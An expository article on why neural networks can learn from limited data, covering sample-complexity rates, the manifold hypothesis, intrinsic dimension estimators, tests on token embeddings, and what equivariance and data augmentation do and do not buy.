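Suppose each input is a list of *D* numbers between 0 and 1, and a learner sees *n* examples whose outputs contain some random noise. A simple method cuts the space of inputs into small cubes of side *h* and answers each new input with the average output of the examples in its cube. The true output varies by about *h* within a cube, which adds a squared error of about *h*². Some noise also survives the averaging. It adds about one divided by the number of examples in the cube, or 1/(*nh*<sup>*D*</sup>) if the examples lie evenly. Smaller cubes reduce the first error and increase the second, and the best compromise makes them roughly equal. With all constants set to one, the squared error is then about

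$$n^{-2/(2+D)}$$

Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no method can guarantee a faster rate for every Lipschitz function, which makes this the minimax rate.

A squared error of 0.01 requires cubes with sides of 0.1. There are 10<sup>*D*</sup> of them and each needs about 100 examples, so the learner needs about 10<sup>*D*+2</sup> examples. An MNIST digit has 28 by 28 pixels, so *D* is 784 and the total is about 10<sup>786</sup>, far more than the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms in the observable universe. Richard Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

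If digits vary in only ten ways, a suitable method can achieve the rate for ten dimensions, however many pixels each image has. The number of examples needed falls to 10<sup>12</sup>, which would still take a person labelling one digit per second nearly 32,000 years. With the 9,840 examples that Le Cun's network learned from, the formula gives a squared error of about 0.22, compared with 0.25 for a program that answers "one half" to every yes-or-no question.

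### Building the answer from small parts

Since real networks learn from far fewer than a trillion examples, something about the function probably helps as well. One candidate is compositional structure, which means that a chain of small steps, each combining only a few quantities, leads from the input to the correct output. A function of eight numbers might combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on:

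$$f(x_1,\dots,x_8) = g_7\big(g_5(g_1(x_1,x_2),\,g_2(x_3,x_4)),\;g_6(g_3(x_5,x_6),\,g_4(x_7,x_8))\big)$$

A learner that assumes only smoothness needs about 10<sup>10</sup> examples of this function. If the seven small functions are smooth too, a learner that exploits the hierarchy needs only about 10<sup>4</sup>, because the exponent depends on each small function's two inputs instead of all eight. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved in 2020 that the best-fitting deep network of a suitable size achieves this kind of rate, apart from logarithmic factors. His theorem doesn't guarantee that ordinary training finds that network.

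Digits plausibly have this structure, since pixels form strokes and strokes form loops and corners. But hierarchy is not enough here either, because the first layer of Le Cun's network takes patches of 5 by 5 pixels as input, and learning a smooth function of 25 free inputs would need 10<sup>27</sup> examples. The patches themselves must also vary in few ways. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, mention a study of 3 by 3 image patches that found them close to a two-dimensional surface. Reducing the free inputs from nine to two reduces the examples needed from 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>4</sup>. The two assumptions therefore complement each other, since hierarchy limits each function to a small patch and the patch's few degrees of freedom reduce the examples needed to learn that function.

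Compositional structure is an assumption about the function, and it constrains the function very little unless it also specifies how smooth each step is and how few inputs each step takes. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s that every continuous function of many variables can be built from addition and continuous functions of one variable. However, the one-variable functions can be so jagged that reducing the problem to one variable no longer helps. Data also contain only the inputs and the final output, and many different hierarchies can produce the same function.

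### A thin surface in a large space

The usual exact form of this assumption is the manifold hypothesis, the hypothesis that data lie on or near a manifold whose dimension is far below the number of values used to record each input. A manifold of dimension *d* is a set that looks like flat *d*-dimensional space from close up, as the surface of the Earth looks flat to someone standing on it. The manifold's dimension is called the intrinsic dimension of the data. Fefferman and colleagues give the example of pictures of an object taken under different lighting and from different camera positions, and attribute such structure to the constraints of physical laws.

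Low dimension alone doesn't make learning feasible. The formula above gives about 1,000 examples for data on a one-dimensional curve, but it leaves out the curve's length because the constants were set to one. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (Kiani, Wang and Weber, 2024) constructs curves that bend gently but pass near exponentially many corners of a high-dimensional cube. On such curves, even the outputs of a small neural network are exponentially hard to learn for a broad class of algorithms that includes most of those used in practice. If a manageable number of samples can cover the manifold, simple interpolation between them works. Kiani and colleagues expect real data to fall between these two cases, where nobody has proved learning either feasible or infeasible.

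A useful version of the hypothesis therefore needs limits on volume and curvature as well as on dimension. The standard measure of curvature is the reach, which is the largest distance r such that every point closer than r to the manifold has a single nearest point on it. The reach of a circle is its radius, because the centre is equally close to every point on the circle. A manifold with a small reach either bends sharply somewhere or nearly touches itself.

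### Estimating dimension from neighbours

We can learn about the shape of a cloud of points in 784 dimensions from the distances between the points, even though we cannot see it. If points lie evenly on a line, doubling the radius around one of them doubles the number of neighbours inside. On a surface, doubling the radius multiplies the number by four, and in *d* dimensions by 2<sup>*d*</sup>. Therefore, in many dimensions, most of a point's near neighbours are at almost the same distance from it.

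A widely used estimator turns this into a formula. Let *T<sub>j</sub>*(*x*) be the distance from the point *x* to its *j*-th nearest neighbour. Using the *k* nearest neighbours, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between the farthest distance and each of the nearer ones. The estimated dimension *m* at *x* is one divided by the average of these logarithms:

$$m = \frac{k-1}{\ln(T_k/T_1) + \ln(T_k/T_2) + \dots + \ln(T_k/T_{k-1})}$$

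The estimate is 1.4 for a point with two neighbours at distances 1 and 2, and 10.5 if the distances are 1 and 1.1. The harmonic mean of these estimates over all the points gives one figure for the whole data set. The formula assumes that the points are independent draws and that their density is constant within each small neighbourhood.

The best-known figures for images come from *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021). They estimated a dimension of 7 to 13 for MNIST, depending on whether they used 3, 5, 10 or 20 neighbours. The estimates were 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, whose small colour photographs have 3,072 values each, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose pictures had 150,528 values each. These dimensions are tiny compared with the numbers of values, but by the earlier calculation ImageNet would still need between 10<sup>28</sup> and 10<sup>45</sup>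 examples. Even if the estimates are right, few degrees of freedom cannot be the whole reason networks learn from images.

To check the estimator, Pope and colleagues used an image generator, a network that turns 128 numbers into a picture. They fixed all but ten of the numbers at zero, so the pictures could vary in at most ten ways, and the estimates settled around ten. Brown, Caterini and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data*, got less reassuring results from a similar generator. Pictures with one free number had an estimated dimension of 3, which is certainly too high. Pictures with 120 free numbers had an estimated dimension of 22, which is probably too low, though the generator may not make real use of all 120.

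Pope and colleagues also ran an experiment that doesn't use the estimator. They generated pictures of two dog breeds from 16, 32, 64 or 128 free numbers and trained networks to tell the breeds apart. Networks needed more training pictures to reach the same test error when the pictures had more free numbers. Resizing the pictures, from 16 pixels a side up to 256, made little or no difference. This is the paper's best evidence that the number of training pictures needed depends on degrees of freedom and not on the number of pixels, because the experimenters controlled both. On real image collections, the number needed broadly followed the estimated dimension, with several exceptions when training sets were small.

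### Why a good fit is not a test

Many programs fit a low-dimensional surface to data, often to draw a map of it. *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) points out that these programs return some smooth structure whether or not the data came from one, and cannot report that none exists. A good fit should therefore not be taken as evidence that the data lie on a manifold.

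A smooth one-dimensional curve can pass through any 100 points scattered at random over a square, even though the points vary in two dimensions. Without limits on the manifold's volume and reach, the manifold hypothesis is true of every finite data set and is therefore uninformative.

The test of Fefferman and colleagues includes those limits. The user scales the data to fit in a ball of radius 1 and chooses a dimension *d*, a maximum volume *V*, a minimum reach *τ* and a tolerance *ε* for the mean squared distance between the data and the manifold. Given enough independent draws, the algorithm returns one of two answers, and with high probability the answer it returns is true:

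- Some *d*-dimensional manifold with volume at most *CV* and reach at least *τ*/*C* has a mean squared distance of at most *Cε* from the data.
- No *d*-dimensional manifold with volume at most *V*/*C* and reach at least *Cτ* comes within *ε*/*C*.

The constant *C* depends only on *d*. If it were 10, the first answer would show that a manifold exists with up to ten times the chosen volume, as little as a tenth of the chosen reach and up to ten times the chosen tolerance. Both statements can be true at once, and then either answer is correct. The test therefore separates clear cases but gives no useful guarantee about those in between.

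The test's main theoretical achievement is that the number of examples it needs does not depend on the number of pixels. In practice, its requirements are still far too large. For a two-dimensional surface with an area of at most 1 and a reach of at least 0.1, tested at a tolerance of 0.01 with *C* set to one, the formulas give about 200 billion examples. The number of arithmetic operations would have about 20 trillion digits. These are worst-case upper bounds, so a better algorithm might need far fewer examples and operations. Robinson and colleagues add that the test is unusable as published because Fefferman and colleagues do not give the values of key constants.

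### Several pieces instead of one

Even a workable test for a single manifold might test the wrong claim. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, but handwritten 1s and 8s need not vary in the same number of ways. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) credits Gilad Lerman and collaborators with observing that real data are more likely to fit a set of manifolds than a single one. Brown and colleagues call this the union of manifolds hypothesis, in which the pieces are disconnected and can have different dimensions. They argue that one can gradually reshape any 2 into any other 2 through a series of 2s, but that reshaping a 2 into an 8 produces intermediate shapes that are neither.

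Brown and colleagues tested for disconnected pieces using a limitation of some image generators. A generator that passes random numbers through a continuous function cannot produce a disconnected set of images, because continuous functions turn connected sets into connected sets. If real images form separate pieces, a single generator must therefore put some images in the gaps, and a separate generator for each piece should do better. For each data set, they compared one generator trained on all the images with a collection of generators, one for each class, trained with the same total computation. As a control, they also trained generators on random groups of images. The table gives each method's score for the difference between generated and real images, where lower is better.

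| Data set | One generator | One per class | One per random group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 19.1 | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothes) | 51.2 | 36.8 | 61.1 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 89.8 | 83.7 | 77.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs, 10 classes) | 146.7 | 133.3 | 154.7 |
| CIFAR-100 (photographs, 100 classes) | 145.0 | 209.9 | 146.5 |

Splitting by class clearly helped on three of the five datasets. On the house numbers, the random groups did best, although a second type of generator did better with the split by class. On CIFAR-100, the split by class did much worse, which Brown and colleagues attribute to having only 500 images per class. Dividing the dataset into ten clusters of similar images instead lowered the score to 134.3, which supports their explanation.

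The random groups show that several generators do not perform better merely because they have more weights. However, the experiment cannot distinguish classes that are fully separate from classes connected by a few ambiguous shapes. If such shapes connected the 2s to the 8s, a single generator would probably still perform poorly. Brown and colleagues accept that some classes may be connected, such as the 1s and 7s of MNIST.

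They then applied the neighbour formula to each class separately. In every data set except the house numbers, the estimates varied widely between classes, and much more than between random subsamples of one class. On CIFAR-100, networks tended to be less accurate on classes with higher estimates, though the correlation was only about −0.25. Giving those classes more weight in training raised accuracy from 61.38% to 61.77%.

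A single dimension estimate for a mixture can be badly misleading. Brown and colleagues combined equal numbers of generated pictures from two sets, with estimated dimensions of 3 and 22, and the estimate for the combined set was 5.

### The tokens of language models

Language models break text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model's first layer replaces each token with a learned list of numbers (768 in GPT-2) called its embedding. Robinson and colleagues tested whether these embeddings lie on a manifold. For each token, they counted how many others lie within a given distance and plotted the count against the distance, both on logarithmic scales. Around a point on a manifold, this plot should be a straight line at distances below the reach, and its slope should be the manifold's dimension. Around GPT-2's token for the hash sign, for example, the slope is about 53.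 They reject the manifold hypothesis at a token if the slope changes significantly.

Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser hypothesis, which they call the fiber bundle hypothesis. Under it, the data can have extra dimensions at small scales that disappear at larger ones, as a long strip of paper looks like a line from far away. The slope can then fall as the distance grows, but it can't rise.

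They applied both tests to four open models at a significance level of 0.001. The chance column shows how many rejections would be expected at that level if every token satisfied the manifold hypothesis.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold rejections | Share of tokens | Expected by chance | Fiber bundle rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 50 | 19 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 32 | 1 |
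| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 32 | 3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 50 | 0 |

Robinson and colleagues describe the rejections as frequent, but the numbers hardly support this. They say that the smallest p-value for each test takes account of multiple testing, but they don't say whether the correction covers all the tokens in a model. If it doesn't, chance could account for most of the rejections. A few would remain, because at least one token in every model has a p-value below the much stricter threshold of 0.05 divided by the number of tokens. One real violation is enough to refute the claim that all the embeddings lie on a manifold with the assumed reach.

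That last condition matters because Robinson and colleagues chose the reach by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that a rejection may therefore indicate a manifold that curves more sharply than they assumed. A sudden change in the density of tokens might also bend the line. Several of the rejected tokens, such as "affect" and "wins", have more than one meaning or grammatical role, which suggests that some of the irregularities come from language itself. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts with such tokens will produce less stable answers, but they did not test this. If the result holds, it also weakens methods for reading a model's internals that assume a smooth space of tokens.

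### What the neighbour distances measure

Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, point out that a model has a finite number of tokens, and any finite set of points has dimension zero. The embeddings therefore trivially form a manifold, however they are arranged. The test of Robinson and colleagues is meaningful only if the tokens are a sample from a larger continuous space. The post office can always collect more digits to fill in the space between the ones it has, but GPT-2's vocabulary is fixed at 50,257 tokens.

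Schulte and Rügamer mainly criticize a popular way of studying trained networks, in which researchers estimate the dimension of the internal representations at each layer. The estimates typically rise in the early layers and fall in the later ones, which researchers have interpreted as the emergence of abstract concepts. But the true dimension cannot rise, because almost all standard layers are Lipschitz functions, which stretch distances by at most a fixed factor. If a certain number of small balls cover a layer's inputs, the same number of balls, enlarged by that factor, will cover its outputs. Dimension measures how fast the required number of balls grows as the balls shrink, so a layer can't spread a line out into a surface, though it can flatten a surface into a line.

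The estimators also underestimate high dimensions, and the error grows with the true dimension. Researchers knew about this bias, and some treated the estimates as lower bounds that were still good enough for comparing layers. Schulte and Rügamer show that these comparisons also fail, because the estimates increase where the true dimension cannot increase. This also happens when the dimension is estimated separately for each class of image, so assuming that the data lie on a union of manifolds does not remove the contradiction.

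Schulte and Rügamer looked for the cause in three language models, using 10,000 passages of text. In the early layers, the representations of different passages move apart, and the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts. The formula depends on the ratios of these distances, so if two neighbours at distances 1 and 2 move to 11 and 12, the estimate rises from 1.4 to 11.5, whatever the true dimension is. The estimates also closely followed a measure of how evenly the variation is spread over different directions. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates reflect this spread.

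Their proof about layers also bears on the estimates for images, because the images must have at least as many dimensions as any later layer. If the higher estimates inside a network are roughly right, the estimate for the images themselves is too low, and ImageNet's true dimension could be far above the estimated 26 to 43. The dog-breed experiment doesn't have this problem, because Pope and colleagues set the number of free inputs themselves.

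Schulte and Rügamer propose, as a minimum requirement for future estimators, that estimates should not rise from one layer to the next. Several common estimators fail this requirement. Passing would not prove much, since an estimator that always returned zero would also pass.

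## The assumption that inputs are symmetric

When inputs have few degrees of freedom, there is less variation to learn about. With a symmetry, the inputs still vary, but the designer already knows how some of that variation affects the answer. For example, describing a molecule's orientation in space takes three numbers, none of which affects its energy.

### What equivariance requires

A function *f* is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in the corresponding way:

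$$f(gx) = g\,f(x)$$

A function *f* is equivariant if transforming its input transforms its output in a corresponding way, for every input *x* and every transformation *g* in some group. A group is a set of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as all rotations. Invariance is the case where the output stays the same, so *f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*). *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (Lippmann and Hamprecht, 2026) gives the example of a molecule. Rotating it leaves its energy unchanged but rotates the forces on its atoms by the same angle, so a good predictor is invariant for energy and equivariant for forces.

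Ordinary networks are not equivariant to rotation. Many of them use a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. This step leaves the arrow (1, 1) unchanged. If the step were equivariant, it would also leave the arrow unchanged after a half turn, which makes it (−1, −1). Instead, the step returns (0, 0).

Designers can give a network a symmetry in two main ways. They can build it in by restricting the network's weights, as Le Cun and colleagues did for shifts, so that it holds exactly for every input. Or they can use data augmentation, training an ordinary network on randomly transformed copies of the inputs, with the outputs transformed to match. The network then learns the symmetry only approximately.

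We usually rely on domain knowledge to decide whether the correct output respects the transformation. Testing this from data alone means testing a conditional independence, namely whether an input's orientation provides any further information about the output once everything else about the input is known.

### Upside-down digits

The equation above is a claim about the function. *To Augment or Not to Augment?* (Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who use equivariant methods often also assume that the distribution is symmetric, meaning that an input and its transformed copies are about equally likely. Nearly all theorems on the benefits of equivariance make the same assumption. It is roughly true of baseballs in photographs, which can appear in any orientation, but not of coffee mugs, which rarely appear upside down.

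Handwritten 6s and 9s show how the two claims can come apart. If the correct reading is the digit that the writer meant, turning the envelope upside down doesn't change it, so the first claim holds. The second fails badly, because hardly any digits reach the machine upside down. This failure is useful to the machine. A loop with a stem rising from it is almost certainly a 6, but a network trained on digits in every orientation has to consider that it might be an upside-down 9, and must look for small differences in shape. (Someone who thinks that an upside-down 6 has become a 9 would say that the first claim fails too. Lawrence and colleagues treat the two as different digits that look alike.)

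In one experiment with MNIST, a network trained on upright digits classified 98.8% of the test digits correctly, and the same kind of network trained on rotated digits classified 97.6% correctly. The first network did better only because the test digits were upright, and its accuracy fell to 40.7% on the same digits rotated at random.

### A classifier that looks for a preferred orientation

People can see that digits have a usual orientation, but a preferred orientation among 100,000 molecules is harder to notice. Lawrence and colleagues test for one as follows:

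1. Split the inputs at random into two halves, ignoring their labels.
2. Apply a random transformation from the group to every input in one half and leave the other half alone.
3. Train a small network to tell which half an input came from.
4. Measure its accuracy on held-out inputs prepared in the same way.

If all orientations are equally likely, rotating the inputs at random does not change their distribution. Then a classifier trained to tell a randomly rotated half of the dataset from the unrotated half cannot do better than 50% except by luck.

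Suppose the group consists of four rotations, by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and every original picture is upright. A quarter of the pictures in the transformed half get a rotation of 0 degrees and remain upright. They make up an eighth of all the pictures, and nothing distinguishes them from the originals. The best strategy is to call every upright picture an original, which is wrong for that eighth, so the best possible accuracy is 87.5%. In general, if a picture can appear in *r* orientations with probabilities *θ*<sub>1</sub> to *θ<sub>r</sub>*, the best accuracy is

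$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \min\!\left(\frac{1}{r},\,\theta_i\right)$$

The maximum accuracy is 50% if the four orientations are equally likely, and 82.5% if 90% of the pictures are upright and the other three orientations share the rest equally. The classifier for MNIST reached 86.9%, close to the maximum for digits that are always upright. For rotations in three dimensions, the maximum is 100%, because a random rotation almost never leaves an object unchanged.

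A high score is strong evidence that the inputs have preferred orientations, provided the transformation leaves no other trace. For example, rotating a pixel image by 30 degrees blends neighbouring pixels, and a classifier could learn to recognise the blur. Quarter turns avoid this problem because they only move pixels.

A score near 50% is weaker evidence, because the test's power depends on the network and the amount of data. When Lawrence and colleagues checked the test on molecules, the score was 50.0% after they rotated every molecule at random and 99.9% after they aligned them. The size of the classifier made little difference. An older kind of test requires the user to choose a formula for how similar two inputs are, and there is no obvious choice for molecules.

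### When symmetry helps on lopsided data

The benchmark datasets were far from symmetric. QM9 contains about 133,000 small organic molecules, and QM7b contains 7,211. ModelNet40 has 12,311 computer models of objects in 40 categories. The table compares the classifier's score with the results of three kinds of training, all tested on inputs in their original orientation. The dipole moment of a molecule measures how unevenly its electric charge is spread. The table gives errors in predicting it in thousandths of an atomic unit for QM7b and thousandths of a debye for QM9.

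| Task | Classifier score | Ordinary training | Random rotations in training | Symmetry built in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 86.9% | 98.8% | 97.6% | 98.0% |
| ModelNet40, accuracy | 93.9% | 78.1% | 62.0% | 60.1% |
| QM7b, error in dipole moment | 89.7% | 100 | 52 | 41 |
| QM9, error in dipole moment | 98.3% | 275 | 245 | 131 |

The test also found strongly preferred orientations in a collection of molecules on catalyst surfaces, and orientation preferences that varied from molecule to molecule in a set of simulations. It also works for symmetries other than rotation. Researchers had turned crystals into text for a language model by listing their atoms, and had found that shuffling the atoms during training made the model worse, although their order has no physical meaning. A classifier could tell shuffled lists from original ones 95% of the time, so the original lists followed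 some convention.

Lawrence and colleagues expected rotating inputs during training to hurt wherever the score was high. It did on MNIST and ModelNet40, but it helped on the molecules, even though QM9 had the highest score.

They suggest that it matters whether orientation predicts the label. To test this, they used a network with random weights to roughly estimate each input's orientation, then tried to predict the label from that estimate alone. On ModelNet40, this gave the right category 12.5% of the time, compared with 8.9% when they first rotated the objects at random. On QM9, orientation reduced the error by only 2% to 5%. They also made a version of QM7b in which every molecule's dipole pointed along the same axis. On that version, orientation reduced the error by about two thirds, and an ordinary network did better than an equivariant one.

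This explains why symmetry can hurt, but not why it helps so much on molecules that all face the same way. Lawrence and colleagues propose that the parts of a molecule are less aligned than the whole. When they cut the QM9 molecules into small neighbourhoods of atoms, the classifier's score fell from 98.3% to 65.9%. A network that recognises a group of atoms in any orientation could then use what it learned from one part of a molecule in another. But equivariance hurt on the ModelNet40 objects, even though their small patches are also nearly symmetric, with a score of 55.6% for patches of ten points. So local symmetry can be at most part of the explanation, and they don't claim to have shown that it is the cause.

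Their mathematical analysis shows that augmentation can do harm even if the correct output is exactly invariant. They consider linear regression in which only some of the features are invariant, and the correct output depends on those alone. With more examples than features, augmentation always helps. For 100 examples, 50 features, 10 of them invariant, and noise of variance 1, it reduces the expected squared error from 1.02 to 0.11. With more features than examples, which is closer to the situation of large networks, augmentation can hurt, because a feature that changes under rotation may still be strongly correlated with one that doesn't. It then provides a second reading of the same quantity, which augmentation makes useless.

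### The price of a nearly true symmetry

In the cases so far, the correct output has respected the symmetry and only the input distribution has not. But the correct output can also break the symmetry slightly. For example, a weather pattern shifted 100 kilometres east would develop in almost the same way, with some differences because it may now be over a coast. A designer then has to decide whether the assumption is still worth making. *The Symmetry Budget* (Mohammad, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact answer for a simple linear model.

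Each input is a list of *d* independent random numbers with variance 1, arranged in a ring. The correct rule multiplies the input by a *d* × *d* matrix of weights to produce another ring of *d* numbers. Each output also contains random noise with standard deviation *σ*. A rule is equivariant if shifting the input by one place shifts the output by one place. Each row of its matrix is then a shifted copy of the row above, so only *d* of the *d*² weights are free. The correct rule's matrix is an equivariant matrix of size 1 plus a deviation of size *ε*, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

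A learner sees *n* examples and may or may not assume the symmetry. With these inputs, its expected squared error on a new example, beyond the unavoidable noise, equals the sum of the squared errors in its weights.

Without the symmetry, the learner estimates *d*² weights. Each has a squared error of about *σ*²/*n*, so the total is *σ*²*d*²/*n*. With the symmetry, the learner estimates only *d* free weights, each of which appears in *d* places. Averaging over those places divides the squared error by *d*, but the error then counts *d* times, so each free weight again contributes *σ*²/*n*. The total from noise is *σ*²*d*/*n*. The learner also misses the deviation entirely, which adds *ε*² however many examples it sees. The two choices are equally good when

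$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} = \frac{\sigma^2 d^2}{n}$$

Solving for *n* gives the number of examples at which the learner should stop assuming the symmetry:

$$n^* = \frac{\sigma^2 d(d-1)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

For *d* = 12, *σ* = 0.5 and *ε* = 0.1, *n*\* is 3,300. In simulations, Mohammad and colleagues measured a crossover at 3,357. If the deviation were half as large, the assumption would be worth keeping for four times as many examples. If the symmetry is exact, the assumption is worth keeping for any number of examples.

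The formula is less accurate when *n*\* is small. For *ε* = 0.8 it predicts 52 examples, but the measured crossover was 70. Replacing *σ*²*d*²/*n* with the exact error of the unrestricted learner, *σ*²*d*²/(*n* − *d* − 1), raises the prediction to about 65. A larger discrepancy remains at *d* = 16 and *ε* = 0.2, where the prediction is 1,500 and the measurement 990. Mohammad and colleagues attribute this to a correction term, but they later measured that term at *d* = 12 and found it was about a tenth of the size they had assumed.

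When the deviation from a doubtful symmetry has no particular structure, the learner should assume either the whole symmetry or none of it. Assuming only part of it would mean, for example, treating shifts by three places as harmless but not shifts by one. If *k* is the number of shifts in the assumed symmetry, the learner has *d*²/*k* free weights, and the part of the deviation that it misses is on average *ε*²(1 − 1/*k*)*d*/(*d* − 1). Both parts of the error are then linear in 1/*k*, so their sum is lowest either at *k* = 1, which assumes no symmetry, or at *k* = *d*, which assumes all of it.

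Partial symmetry is worth assuming if the deviation respects it. Suppose the twelve numbers are monthly figures, and the rule treats all quarters of the year almost alike but distinguishes the months within a quarter. Mohammad and colleagues simulated a rule of this kind, in which a learner that assumed the full symmetry missed a squared deviation of 0.129 and one that assumed only the quarterly symmetry missed 0.0064. Equating errors as before, the full symmetry should be best up to about 49 examples, the quarterly symmetry from there to about 4,200, and no symmetry after that. The simulations agree with this. (The paper's printed formula for such cases contradicts its measured deviations, and its main theorem calls a correction convex that is in fact concave. Neither slip affects the crossover formula.)

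The model does not bear on the second claim, since its inputs are equally likely in every shifted position. It is also linear, although small nonlinear networks behaved similarly. With *ε* = 0.4, the symmetric network did better with 800 examples and worse with 3,200. The greater obstacle to using the formula is that nobody knows *ε* for real data. Mohammad and colleagues call estimating it an open problem, so a postal engineer cannot yet calculate how many digits she would need before dropping the shift assumption.

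Assuming the wrong symmetry can be worse than assuming none. In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) trained networks on points around a centre, with labels that alternated like the petals of a flower. A network that averaged its answers over rotations by the wrong angle needed more examples than one that assumed no symmetry. The study is exploratory, but Adly considers this its most reliable result. The study also reports that an augmented network whose answers were averaged over rotated copies matched the equivariant one exactly. This is weaker evidence for augmentation than it seems, because the augmented network also averaged over those copies during training, so both networks were doing the same computation.

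### Does building it in still matter at scale?

The linear model suggests that building in a slightly false symmetry should become harmful as data accumulate. Many people in machine learning go further and expect that, with enough data and computing power, a network will learn even an exact symmetry by itself, so building it in is wasted effort.

The best-known example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. AlphaFold 2 had rotational symmetry built in. AlphaFold 3 (2024) dropped it and used data augmentation instead, and *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lists several scientific models that have done the same. So a leading system can do without built-in rotational symmetry, but we can't conclude that the symmetry was useless, because the two versions differ in many other ways.

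In a more controlled comparison, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024, *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?*) trained an ordinary transformer and an equivariant one to predict how solid objects move as they fall and collide. The equivariant transformer's error was about half the ordinary one's at every amount of training computation they tried, from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations. By their fitted curve, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. The advantage may be smaller in practice, because models with the same operation count differed in training time by up to a factor of ten, and the equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently.

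When data was limited instead of computation, the equivariant transformer's lead over the ordinary transformer grew, but augmentation closed the gap. The ordinary transformer needed thousands of passes through the data to catch up, with new random rotations each time, so augmentation could make up for a shortage of data but not of computation.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of assuming symmetry grows with scale. They trained four kinds of network to predict the energy of molecules and the forces on their atoms, using up to 34 million examples. For each kind, the error fell as a power of the amount of computation. The last column is calculated from the exponents they reported.

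| Network | Geometric information it uses | Exponent | Error left after ten times the computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Raw positions, no rotational symmetry | 0.14 | 72% |
| EGNN | Equivariant vectors | 0.17 | 67% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 56% |
| eSEN | Equivariant quantities more detailed than vectors | 0.40 | 40% |

The order was the same when they measured training time instead of operations. Augmentation prevented overfitting when they trained the unconstrained network repeatedly on 1% of the data, but left its exponent at about 0.14. Adding a penalty for answers that violate the symmetry did not change the exponent either, and each training step took six times as much computation.

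Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers shouldn't leave fundamental symmetries for the network to discover. However, the last three networks in the table, which they class as equivariant, have exponents that differ much more from one another than EGNN's differs from the unconstrained network's. Using more detailed geometric quantities in eSEN also improved its exponent, although the network was equivariant either way. Much of the growing advantage therefore seems to come from how well a network describes geometry, not from equivariance alone. They note that rotations account for only three of the roughly 3*n* numbers that describe *n* atoms, which seems too few to explain such a large effect.

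To test what a plain transformer can learn from limited augmentation, Santos-Escriche and colleagues trained small transformers to classify shapes made of points, showing them a fixed number of transformed copies of each shape. The transformers easily learned to ignore shifts and changes of scale, and this carried over to larger changes than they had seen in training. Rotations took more copies, combinations of these transformations were harder, and distortions that change angles were hardest.

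Part of the reason is that a transformer compares points in pairs, computing for each pair a score *x<sub>i</sub>*<sup>T</sup>*Bx<sub>j</sub>*, where *B* is a learned matrix of weights. If *B* is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the points' distances from the origin and the angle between them, and rotating the whole shape changes neither. The transformer can therefore become insensitive to rotation by learning a *B* of this form. In a transformer trained on 16 rotated copies of each shape, the attention patterns computed from these scores stayed nearly the same when the researchers rotated a new shape. A simpler network without pairwise comparisons did much worse.

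For photographs, built-in symmetry helped most when data were scarce. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, built symmetry under quarter turns into a modern convolutional network and compared it with the original on nine collections of 3,300 to 262,000 images. Trained from scratch, the new version was more accurate on all nine, by an average of 10.26 percentage points. The advantage fell by 9.72 points for every tenfold increase in training images, which suggests it would vanish at about 267,000. When both versions were first trained on ImageNet, a much larger collection, the original was more accurate by 2.84 points. Adding quarter turns to the original's training data lowered its accuracy by 7.71 points.

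Hölzl and colleagues also ran the classifier test, but its score did not predict where the symmetry would help. Photographs of aircraft had the strongest preferred orientation and scored 87.6%, about the maximum for quarter turns. Yet they gained the most from the symmetry, 27.87 points. Microscope slides of tissue have no natural orientation and scored 50.2%, but gained only 1.85 points.

The best version of the network was not invariant, which helps explain the aircraft result. It used the same detectors for all four orientations, but its last step received the orientation of each pattern they found, so the network could use the fact that aircraft are usually upright. A version that discarded the orientation was 4.97 points less accurate on average. The successful design therefore assumed that the same local patterns matter in every orientation, but not that every orientation is equally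 likely.

### What could reconcile these results

Some of the disagreement may come from differences in how exact the symmetry is. The laws governing forces and collisions are exactly symmetric, so *ε* is zero and, under the linear model, there is no point at which to drop the assumption. Rotating a photograph doesn't change its correct label either, but it may change the best guess if the photograph is unclear. If a smudged digit could be a 6 or a 9, the best guess depends on which way up it is, because digits are usually upright. An uneven distribution of orientations can therefore act like a small positive *ε*, and a built-in invariance would then make predictions worse once there are enough data.

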